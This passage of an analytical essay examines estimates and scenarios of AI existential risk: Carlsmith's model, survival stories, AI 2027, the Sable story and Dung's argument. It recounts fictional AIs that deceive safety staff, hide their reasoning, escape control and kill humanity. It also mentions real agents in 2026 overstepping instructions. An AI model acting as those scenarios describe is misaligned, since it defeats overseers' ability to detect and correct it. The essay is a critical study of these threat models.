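They consider the strong optimist unreasonable, because each way of surviving faces a serious difficulty. For example, AI is attracting a great deal of talent and money, and a ban would need the whole world to agree while every country had a reason to cheat. They conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 per cent, if neither plateau occurs, to keep the total risk at or below 5 per cent.

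The paper's arithmetic contains two slips. A hesitant pessimist, who gives each way of surviving a 5 to 25 per cent chance, should put the chance of destruction between 32 and 81 per cent, but the paper gives the lower figure as 24. The paper also says that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. In fact, the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99 per cent and the pessimist's is 34.4 per cent, so the optimist's is just under three times as high.

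The period the paper covers, a few thousand years, matters more. Newport's doubts about superintelligence may be a good reason to expect a plateau until 2040 but are a much weaker reason to expect one until 5000. The long period also makes oversight harder to sustain. If people had a 1 per cent chance of losing control in each century, they would have a 26 per cent chance of losing it at some point in 3,000 years.

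Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, welcomes the approach in a commentary on the paper. She observes that people debating existential risk usually assume that humanity carries on and ask what could go wrong, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume destruction and ask what could save people. The change usefully challenges optimists, but the starting assumption also needs a defence. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately don't discuss how AI would destroy humanity. Their four ways of surviving don't include the remote communities that made RAND's plague case so difficult. A reader who thinks these communities matter can only count them as part of the technical plateau, by saying that an AI system unable to reach them isn't yet "extremely powerful".

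The paper also includes an example of dependence between steps. In this scenario, a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since no disaster happens, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Good oversight therefore makes a ban less likely. The formula can account for this, but only if the reader considers it when choosing a probability for the ban.

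### How the form of the question changes the answer

Carlsmith's calculation and the one in *AI Survival Stories* both multiply the probabilities of things that must all go wrong for catastrophe to happen, although they look like opposites. Each of Carlsmith's premises, if false, gives humanity a way to survive. He in effect assigns a 35 per cent chance that humanity survives because nobody can build APS systems, a further chance that it survives because nobody has much reason to build them, and so on.

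Omissions bias the two calculations in opposite directions. Carlsmith follows one route to catastrophe, so the real risk is higher than his total if he has left out others. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, a forum post that ranks scenarios by how ashamed people should be of failing to prevent them, makes this criticism of his report and others that break a single story of failure into several claims. Cappelen and colleagues list ways to survive, and missing one would make their total too high. A fifth way with an even chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3 per cent. They leave adding "other survival stories" as an exercise for the reader.

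Some people think that survival requires several things to go right at once, which is a much more pessimistic claim than either of these. Soares has published a list of this kind. The difference is enormous when someone knows very little. Suppose a person has no idea about six questions and answers 50 per cent to each:

| Form of the argument | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe happens only if six things all go wrong | 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6% |
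| Catastrophe happens unless six things all go right | 1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98.4% |

She knows equally little in both cases, and the gap between 1.6 and 98.4 per cent comes entirely from the form of the argument.

So the form needs its own defence. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) reports Soares's reason, which is that many groups are working on advanced AI and any of them could cause a catastrophe. Someone would therefore have to build a safe system and use it quickly to protect everyone from the unsafe ones. Others reply that humanity has survived past threats without ever having a complete plan. Both can be right about different barriers. A ban on dangerous research works only if every capable country complies, but a blackout can end if the engineers return, the neighbours send generators or someone improvises a repair. A careful analyst would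 follow Barrett and Baum and choose the gate separately for each part of the tree.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also recommends at least pairing the estimate of catastrophe with an estimate of the chance of a good outcome, and reconciling the two. Carlsmith replies that the chance of a nearly ideal future depends on many things outside his report, such as whether people misuse AI systems that work as intended and whether the future turns out mediocre without any catastrophe. The two probabilities therefore need not add up to 100 per cent, so the chance of a good outcome can't serve as a simple check on the chance of catastrophe.

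### When experts disagree

Open Philanthropy asked several AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report and assign their own probabilities to his premises. Martin and colleagues used the results to build an interactive model with six sliders that change the overall probability. The reviewers' median overall estimate was 9.15 per cent, but their answers varied greatly, and a few were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem. Martin and colleagues therefore fitted a probability distribution to the answers to each question. In the combined result, about a tenth of the estimates exceed 17 per cent and a twentieth exceed 27 per cent.

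Allowing for uncertainty in this way can make the risk appear to shrink, although knowing less should not in itself make people safer. Froolow argued in an essay that the risk does shrink, and Martin and colleagues reproduced the effect. As they allowed more uncertainty around Carlsmith's six figures, the median estimate fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent.

The explanation lies in the difference between a median and a mean. Take two premises, and suppose that half of the experts give each one 10 per cent and the other half give it 90. The average for each premise is 50 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives 25. If the two sets of answers are unrelated, there are four equally likely combinations:

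| First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The median product is 9 per cent, but the mean is still 25 per cent. Someone deciding what to do about the risk needs the mean, because a one-in-four chance that the risk is 81 per cent ought to count for a lot.

It gets worse if the answers are related. Martin and colleagues use the identity

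E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E stands for the mean, and the covariance, cov, is positive when high values of x tend to go with high values of y. Suppose the experts who say 90 per cent to one premise also say 90 to the other. Then the only products are 1 and 81 per cent, and the mean rises to 41. Martin and colleagues think that the answers to Carlsmith's questions probably are related, but their model treats them as independent. It could therefore understate the average risk even if every expert's figures were sensible.

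The model also lets users discount the whole argument. Carlsmith's premises give an "inside view", which is based on reasoning about causes. An "outside view" is based on how similar claims have fared. Earlier predictions of disaster, for example, have often been wrong, partly because people responded to the warnings. As with Alexander's base rates, other comparisons suggest the opposite. To take invented figures, someone who got 9 per cent from the premises and 1 per cent from the outside view would end up at 7 per cent if she gave the premises three times as much weight, and at 5 per cent if she weighted the two equally. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended equal weights.

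They also had trouble with some of the premises. A trillion dollars of damage is an odd requirement for a scenario in which an AI system gains its power legally, or manipulates people without anyone noticing. And even if safe APS systems are very difficult to build, the most careful developers might build them, and those systems could help defend against the dangerous ones. Anyone who puts a number on premise 4 therefore has to consider worlds with and without such defenders.

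### Whether this is the model Cowen asked for

The interactive version of Carlsmith's argument meets Cowen's demand for assumptions that anyone can inspect. A reader who would give premise 3 a probability of 10 per cent can enter that figure and see the result. But almost nothing in the calculation can be checked against data, because the inputs are opinions and the output is those opinions multiplied together. A simple epidemic model, by contrast, uses measured rates of infection and recovery to produce a curve of cases, and if the rates are wrong, the curve departs from the real one within weeks.

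A defender in the comments on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* thinks this standard is too strict. The commenter points out that nobody has an equation for the chance of a war over Taiwan, and that people who need an estimate use war games and expert judgement. Forecasts of COVID-19 also combined an epidemic model with much rougher ideas about how the public would behave. This is a fair defence of premise 5, which depends heavily on how people respond. It's less convincing for premise 3, a largely technical question on which researchers could collect evidence.

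*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a blog post for sceptical economists, quotes Cowen's challenge and tries to answer it in the terms of his own discipline. Economists usually start from what each party wants and can do, and work out how they will behave. Such a model, unlike a list of opinions, can give a surprising answer. One objection on the LessWrong copy of the post is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. An AI system might therefore end up with more by keeping people alive and trading with them. The objection holds only while people produce more for the AI than it could make from the resources they use. If people supplied goods worth 10 units but used land and energy from which the AI could make 15, trade wouldn't protect them. This disagreement is at least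 about quantities, which is closer to what Cowen asked for.

Other economic models don't try to explain the catastrophe at all. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) when a society should accept some risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth. He takes the risk as given. The idea is easy to show in a much simpler form than his. Let V₀ be the value people place on their future without advanced AI, V₁ the value with it if they survive, and p the chance that it kills them, with extinction valued at zero. The gamble is worth taking if

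(1 − p) × V₁ > V₀, or p < 1 − V₀ / V₁

If V₀ is 100 and V₁ is 125, people should accept any risk below 20 per cent. If they're already so comfortable that extra wealth would add little to their lives, V₁ might be only 102, and the limit falls to about 2 per cent.

This shows how precise an estimate of p needs to be, though it doesn't help with Cowen's question about how the world would end, because p has to come from somewhere else. Carlsmith's 5 per cent and his later figure of more than 10 are both too high for someone whose limit is 2 per cent, and both below the limit for someone who sets it at 20, so long as the later figure isn't far above 10. The choice between the two figures matters only to people whose limit lies between them.

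### Do the numbers have any basis?

Probabilities for the end of human control cannot be checked the way weather forecasts can, because the event will happen at most once. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days can count how often it rained. If it rained on 40 of them, her forecasts are poor. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that one expert on AI risk may say 15 per cent where another says 80, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists.

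In a forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) stayed sceptical about AI risk even when they agreed with the specialists on many predictions about AI itself. One of them, Peter McCluskey, suspected that when participants changed their minds it was mostly "the blind leading the blind". Carlsmith has a sense that detailed visions of the future of this kind are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed beforehand. He also points out that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. The reviewers whose median was 9.15 per cent worked on AI safety, so that figure shouldn't be taken for the view of experts in general.

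He replies that people can't avoid making such judgements. A government that funds or declines to fund safety research is acting on a view of how large the risk is, whether or not it writes down a number. A phrase like "significant risk" can mean 1 per cent to one reader and 50 per cent to another, and they may never discover that they disagree. Martin and colleagues give an example from California, where environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies had argued for decades over what to do with old oil platforms. With a shared model, they began to discuss particular assumptions, and 20 of the 22 organisations eventually agreed on a plan. The result is encouraging, but the problem was a little easier than AI risk because engineers can inspect an oil platform.

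I think the reply is a good reason to write the numbers down, but not to quote the total as a finding.

Low estimates need reasons just as high ones do. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objects to the common habit of calling a very high probability of catastrophe extreme and a very low one conservative. In the scheme of *AI Survival Stories*, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent is making four very confident claims and needs reasons for them.

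The evidence for some of the premises can also improve over time. Carlsmith gave premise 4 a 35 per cent chance of being false, partly because he expected warning signs before any trillion-dollar disaster. The intrusions of 2026 are far smaller than that, but they look like the kind of warning he had in mind. They could push his figure either way, because they make it more plausible that agents will overstep their instructions but also give companies and governments an early chance to respond. A revised figure would need to account for that response as well as for what the agents did.

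## Dated narrative scenarios and how they have held up

Two works from 2025 each tell a complete story in which AI kills everyone, in an attempt to explain how one step leads to the next. A probability for each step doesn't explain this. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose middle chapters are about Sable, a fictional AI system.

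Kokotajlo's team says its goal is "predictive accuracy" and invites readers to check the dates, so its scenario is wrong if the events don't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable as an illustration of one way their general argument could come true, and don't expect events to follow it. Because their story only has to be possible, real events can hardly count against it, but they can't do much to confirm it either.

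### The story of *AI 2027*

To avoid singling out a real company, AI Futures Project invents an American developer, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain numbers its AI models. In outline:

1. In early 2026 Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than its staff could alone.
2. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and both governments start to treat AI as an arms race.
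3. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which writes code better than any person, and runs 200,000 copies of it.
4. By September Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research. Its training rewarded success much more than honesty, and it has come to want influence and more research, with no concern for people. Safety staff find signs that it is working against them.
5. In October someone leaks their memo. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because DeepCent is only two months behind.
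6. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. By giving excellent advice, Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and the US government.
7. In 2028 the United States and China each let AI run new factories, for fear of the other's weapons. By the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month.
8. In 2029 the two countries' AI systems negotiate a peace deal in which one new system replaces them both. It secretly serves their aims.
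9. In mid-2030 the new system wants the land that people occupy. It kills most of them with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

There is also a second ending, in which the committee chooses to slow down and people stay in control.

### Where the trend lines stop

To support its scenario, Kokotajlo's team published forecasts of when AI would automate coding, how fast AI would improve after that, and what goals it might have. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. It acknowledges that the support is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

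Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. One such trend is the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that this length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since.

In 2027 the trend lines become a much weaker guide, because AI's help with AI research starts to have major effects. For each new milestone, the team estimates how long people would need to reach it without AI's help, then shortens that time to account for the help. By September 2027 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 times as fast as they would without AI, so four years of ordinary progress takes about a month. On these estimates, AI goes from superhuman coding in March to superintelligence in December. The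 team thinks the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

From October 2027 onward, the team is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, and it labels these guesses as such. It compares the task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Soares relies on the same comparison, but the team draws a different lesson from it. It believes the project would have lost much of its value if it had simply asserted that the AI would find a way to win.

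Some of the most important steps aren't based on any trend. The team says researchers don't agree about what goals such systems would have, and it picks one hypothesis to be concrete. Nobody could extrapolate a 6–4 vote either, and one changed vote would have produced a tie. The robot factories have partial support. The team correctly points out that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, but this is far from showing that robots could run mines and power stations.

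The dates need similar care. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By the time the team published it, 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode), but AI Futures Project notes that its members' median dates were somewhat later. To see how both can be true, suppose someone gives these invented chances for the arrival of a superhuman coder:

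| Year | Chance of arrival that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 17% | 25% |
| 2028 | 13% | 38% |
| 2029 | 10% | 48% |
| 2030 | 7% | 55% |

She thinks 2027 is the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, but she gives a 75 per cent chance that the year will pass without one. Her median is 2030, as Lifland's was.

### The story of Sable

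In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company leaves its AI, Sable, working on hard mathematical problems overnight. Sable finds that it wants things its makers would not allow, and it spreads beyond their control. It raises money and recruits people who don't know what they are working for. Later it causes an epidemic, and the survivors give it more and more computers and robots in the search for treatments. Eventually it can run industry without people and has no further use for them.

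In keeping with their chess argument, Yudkowsky and Soares think the real course of events would almost certainly differ from Sable's. So a reader can find the epidemic unconvincing without refuting the book, and a gripping story isn't much evidence for it. A story in which every step is possible can rebut the claim that no route to catastrophe exists, but it can't show that the route is likely.

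| Question | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Is the endpoint clear? | Yes, extinction in mid-2030 | Yes, extinction, without a date |
| Does every step have a cause? | Mostly, but the motive for the killing is thin | Mostly, but much depends on Sable's cleverness |
| Are there barriers and human responses? | Many up to late 2027, few afterwards | Few, because people don't know what they face |
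| Could a date or number prove it wrong? | Yes, for the early steps | No |

Both stories avoid the main difficulties in RAND's cases by giving the AI control before it kills everyone. Sable keeps people alive while it needs workers. In *AI 2027*, governments waive the rules for the new factories, so the planning objections and protesters Walsh points to don't become much of an obstacle. The *AI 2027* team also avoids assuming that AI can talk anyone into anything. It thinks the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, which is much easier to defend.

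The strongest part of *AI 2027* is its explanation of why barriers fail. OpenBrain's tests detect the problem, a whistleblower tells the press, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. These all fail because American leaders are afraid of losing to China.

The killing itself is less well supported. Just beforehand, the AI system has little trouble getting permission to build wherever people live. The only reason given for killing them is that they have become too much of an impediment, and it isn't obvious why a system with that much influence couldn't move them. A reader could accept the story up to 2029 and expect it to end in permanent disempowerment rather than killing.

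### How the predictions have scored

In a 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo correctly anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million, though he also got many things wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares his team's later scenario, AI 2027, with what happened in 2025. It calculates that overall progress was 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, so something that takes 13 months in the story takes 20 in reality.

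| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | They seemed to be 0 to 2 months behind |

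The programming score had started at 72 per cent, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, but some were easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that one long passage about how companies train AI was already true when they published it.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where progress mostly kept pace with the forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that these seven would not dominate. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84.

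In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised their estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 per cent, with 75 as a working figure. The rise may not mean that AI had sped up, because they had dropped some old predictions, including the badly wrong one about the programming score. The AI Futures Project blog listed no later grading as of 24 November 2026.

The August update also reports misses that matter more to the plot. In the story, China's leaders start to merge their country's AI companies in mid-2026 and direct most new chips to one vast site. As far as Lifland and colleagues can tell, nothing like that has happened. Fear of China overcomes every barrier in late 2027, so a weaker Chinese effort would make their failure less believable. Some pressure would remain, because by one index Chinese models were only about four months behind, and other American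 companies were closer still. A second miss makes the story more believable, if anything. OpenBrain improves its security by mid-2026 but still loses a model to spies, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that the real companies have reached even that level of security.

The team graded its own work, which is a reason for caution, but it published each prediction and result so that others could disagree. Critics have made dated predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical blog post, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself and "nothing particularly scary" will have happened. The first prediction is useful, though people will argue over "meaningfully". The second is nearly impossible to grade, since the intrusions of 2026 already scare some people and not others.

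### The quarrel over the timeline model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the computer model behind the coding forecast. The result, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argues, is much less rigorous than it looks. The most striking objection concerns a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40 per cent of the probability. On this curve the length of task that AI can complete first takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time for n doublings is therefore

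Months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The first ten doublings of task length take about 29 months, and the next thirty take only 15. The total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings follow, so the curve predicts that AI will be able to do infinitely long tasks in less than four years. This prediction holds almost regardless of what AI can do today. When a Reddit user changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave 2035 as the median date for a superhuman coder.

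titotal found other problems. The forecasters had fitted a curve to test results but put their own guesses into the simulation instead. A graph that they shared widely didn't come from the model. And with only 11 data points, very different curves fit about equally well. titotal drew six, which put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several of the corrections, agreed that the graph was misleading and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. But he defended using judgement where data are missing and thought that a superhuman coder by 2027 was still a serious possibility. A revised model, with medians of 2029 and 2030, put the chance of this at roughly 25 to 40 per cent. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't move the team's overall median much, but later edited the reply to say that it might. *Analyzing a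 critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a blog post, welcomes titotal's work but argues that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

titotal has the better of the argument about the model, which added less to the forecasters' own judgement than its graphs suggested. That doesn't make the judgement wrong, and titotal offers no rival date. The faulty graph also affected the later grading. Measured against it, progress on METR's coding tasks had run at 66 per cent of the predicted pace, but measured against a typical run of the actual model it had run at 104 per cent.

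The August 2026 update relies less on METR's trend and more on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In its simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace the programmers:

Months to go = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

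This is easier to inspect, but today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found values as low as 1.04. METR believes these are too low, and Kokotajlo treats them as roughly the minimum. With 1.04, the formula gives about 44 months instead of 21.

### What early success leaves untested

If events move at 75 per cent of the story's pace, they take a third longer. Lifland and colleagues use that figure to estimate that AI will automate coding in mid-2027. The same arithmetic would move the story's extinction date from mid-2030 to early 2032, but the new date would be meaningless, because revenue and coding scores provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system will try to kill people.

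*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which everyone dies and one in which people stay in control. They share every event up to the committee's vote in October 2027, so even if every prediction until then came true, that wouldn't favour one ending over the other.

Early predictions that come true are still some evidence. Suppose a reader starts with the invented probabilities in the second column below, and gives the early predictions an 80 per cent chance of coming true if AI is going to boom and a 20 per cent chance if it is going to stall.

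| Future | Before | After the early predictions come true |
|---|---|---|
| AI booms and takes over | 10% | 14% |
| AI booms and people keep control | 50% | 71% |
| AI stalls | 40% | 14% |

Takeover becomes a little more likely because a stall becomes less likely, but a boom under human control remains five times as likely as takeover.

Even the step from test scores to automated research is open to dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores but disagree about when AI will match people at most work, because they disagree about how much the scores mean. A reader commenting on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading raised a similar problem about the AI's goals. Coding scores can show that a model codes well, but no comparable score shows whether it is aligned, and in the story Agent-4 takes care to look aligned.

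Some of the middle steps are easier to check. In the story, OpenBrain's models switch in March 2027 from reasoning in written words to reasoning in long strings of numbers that people can't read, which helps Agent-4 hide what it is doing. AI Futures Project says that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest, readable English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". Outsiders can't inspect unreleased models, but a company could tell them which kind of reasoning its models use.

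## What has passed peer review

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on a website, and a trade publisher released *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so neither story went through journal peer review. Two groups of researchers have searched academic databases for peer-reviewed work on AI catastrophe.

### Two searches of the literature

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, carried out the larger search. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases that index selected journals, for papers in English that mention AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that mention rogue or uncontrollable AI. They found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

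Many of the 81 papers predict when AI will match human abilities, or calculate the probability of a disaster. According to Bareis and colleagues, almost none discusses the material, economic or institutional conditions such an AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and regulation. Most treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. If Bareis and colleagues are right, refereed papers tend to leave out the same things as Chin's sudden pathway, which doesn't explain how the AI gets its laboratories and factories.

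Bareis and colleagues don't say how many papers they mean by "almost none", and other readers might count differently. For instance, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Dung, 2025) discusses at length the commercial and military incentives to build powerful AI and the falling price of computing. They cite the paper for its date of 2100 but don't mention this discussion. They have published their list of papers, so readers can check the finding themselves.

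Not all of the 81 papers describe a pathway to catastrophe, either. One is about what to do about AI systems that suffer, and another is a proposal for humanoid robots as humanity's heirs. The search also missed papers outside the two databases, papers in other languages and papers from 2025 or later, including the conference paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues.

Bareis and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that these AI futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. A paper that doesn't explain where an AI system gets its electricity has a gap in its argument, but that doesn't show the system couldn't get any. They also complain that no paper starts from conditions such as inflation, right-wing populism or the rise of Africa. A scenario about an engineered plague should explain who runs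 the laboratory, but it probably doesn't need an inflation forecast.

The earlier search was stricter. For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), McLean, Read and colleagues searched three databases in August 2020 for journal articles on the risks of AI with human-level intelligence or above. They found 136 records and kept 16 articles, five of which came from the reference lists of the others. Eight of the 16 are philosophical discussions, five use some kind of model, two assess existing standards or laws, and one is a survey.

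Only three of the 16 describe what the AI system would do, such as drive vehicles or run a smart home. McLean and colleagues think this is a serious weakness, because most formal methods of risk assessment start from a description of a system's tasks and goals, so they can't be applied to an unspecified "AGI".

The literature has surely grown, but the increase from 16 papers to 81 in four years doesn't measure how fast, because the two searches used different terms and different rules for which papers to include. For example, McLean and colleagues excluded conference papers, although they acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new research at conferences.

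### Which pathways have been refereed

McLean and colleagues reviewed 16 articles and found that only Barrett and Baum's fault tree considers society's rules, outside restraints on the AI and safe design of the AI together. The table lists the fault tree with later work that traces a route to catastrophe. The table is incomplete, and the papers most likely to be missing are conference papers from 2025 and 2026.

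| Paper | Venue and year | Endpoint | Steps | Barriers | Human response | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, 2016 | Major catastrophe, not defined | A fault tree, up to the AI's decisive advantage | Yes | Only as safety measures | None |
| Dung | *AI & Society*, 2025 | Permanent disempowerment by 2100, most likely extinction | Five premises | Yes, as objections | Yes, as objections | A date, no probabilities |
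| Kasirzadeh | *Philosophical Studies*, 2025 (preprint 2024) | Collapse without recovery | Six, in the example set in 2040 | Few | Protests and failed coordination | Some about society, no probabilities |
| Kulveit and colleagues | International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025 | Permanent disempowerment | Feedbacks in place of events | Yes, weakening over time | Yes, weakening over time | None |
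| Cappelen and colleagues | A journal hosted by the University of Cologne, 2026; refereeing unconfirmed | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | None; four ways to survive | Yes, four | A ban, or oversight | Yes, for imaginary readers |

The outcomes these papers consider differ more than their titles suggest. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices, though not if AI systems merely hold political power. Their estimates therefore can't be compared directly with estimates of extinction risk.

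None of the four papers that certainly passed peer review gives a probability for any step. Bareis and colleagues found probability calculations throughout the literature, but the ones they quote are mostly about dates or the total risk. In one, Alexey Turchin gives a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI within a few years and, instead of describing a pathway, assumes that it will pose an existential risk as soon as it exists.

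The peer-reviewed work that describes a system most exactly has a much milder outcome. After their review, McLean and his collaborators began to specify imaginary AI systems themselves. *Forecasting Emergent Risks in Advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2022), published in *Ergonomics*, considers an AGI that manages a road network. It uses the "broken links" method, in which analysts map how tasks, people, machines and information depend on one another, then break each connection in turn and ask what would go wrong.

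The same group has studied an imaginary combat drone under AGI control in two papers. The first, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues), is a refereed conference paper. The second, *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues), finds five kinds of risk: poor performance, misaligned goals, superintelligence, too much control, and enfeeblement, the loss of human ability that comes with dependence.

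This approach would suit the grid example well. One of the connections is the fault report that the AI agent sends to the engineers. An analyst who considered what would happen if that connection failed would arrive at step 3 without having to invent a story. She would still need other methods to estimate how often the connection fails, or to judge whether a blackout would kill millions.

### Dung's argument, premise by premise

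Leonard Dung, a philosopher, complains that most arguments for extreme risk from AI appear in blog posts and on forums. Critics therefore lack a clear target, and he thinks the quality of their criticism is low as a result. He offers them five premises, given here in shortened form:

1. By 2100 humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI, someone will build it.
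3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned version.
4. If someone builds a misaligned version, some AI of this kind will try to disempower humanity.
5. If AI of this kind tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

If all five premises are true, AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung doesn't give his own probabilities but invites readers to supply theirs. A reader who gave the premises 80, 80, 70, 50 and 99 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones are true, would multiply them to get about 22 per cent. Dung treats any such result as a lower bound, because people could also deliberately build an AI system to seize power.

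**Premise 1.** Dung thinks humanity can build such AI because language models have kept improving as developers made them larger. He cites a projection that the computing power available for the biggest models will grow about ten-billionfold between 2025 and 2100. He adds that 2100 is further in the future than the start of AI research, in 1956, is in the past. Some critics say language models lack something essential, such as a model of the world or the ability to learn from little data. He replies that existing models already have versions of most of these abilities.

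He argues mainly by analogy that such AI could overpower humanity. Humans control other mammals because they think better, so something that thinks better than humans could control humans. He adds that AI systems would work faster, never tire and run as hundreds of thousands of copies, and that people might well give them control of infrastructure.

Dung calls an AI system "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. Premise 1 therefore has to account for every physical obstacle to taking control, including the need for factories, soldiers and electricity, and he doesn't examine any of these in detail. The analogy with mammals does little to help, because early humans already had hands, didn't depend on the work of other mammals to survive, and had many thousands of years to become dominant.

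**Premise 2.** Dung expects people to keep building more powerful systems because companies want money and armies want an advantage. He also expects that once one organisation can build AGI, many others will soon be able to, because ideas spread and computing gets cheaper. Eventually small groups of citizens could build it, and even strict surveillance might not stop them all.

He considers three objections. Countries have limited nuclear weapons by agreement, but a nuclear project is large and easy to monitor, and it doesn't make anyone rich. Nobody wants to be disempowered, but some developers will underestimate the danger. And a failed attempt by a weaker AI system might frighten people into a ban, but a clever system might wait until it expected to win. The last reply is less convincing than the other two because it assumes that the first AI system with dangerous goals will also judge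 its own chances well, whereas the agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 didn't wait until they were powerful enough to avoid the consequences.

**Premise 3.** Dung calls an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its designers want. Developers have to specify the right goals and make sure the system still pursues them in situations that did not come up in training. A very capable system could also pretend to be aligned, and developers might get no second chance if it fooled them. With many developers at work, all of them would have to succeed.

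Dung thinks it would take a good deal of luck for the first well-behaved AGI to protect everyone from the rest. Alignment would have to be fairly easy, the methods that work on weak systems would have to work on strong ones, the first developer would have to be responsible, and its AI would have to be able to stop all the others.

But his definition counts a system as misaligned even if its goals almost exactly match its designers' goals. That makes premise 3 easy to accept, but the argument then depends more on the next premise.

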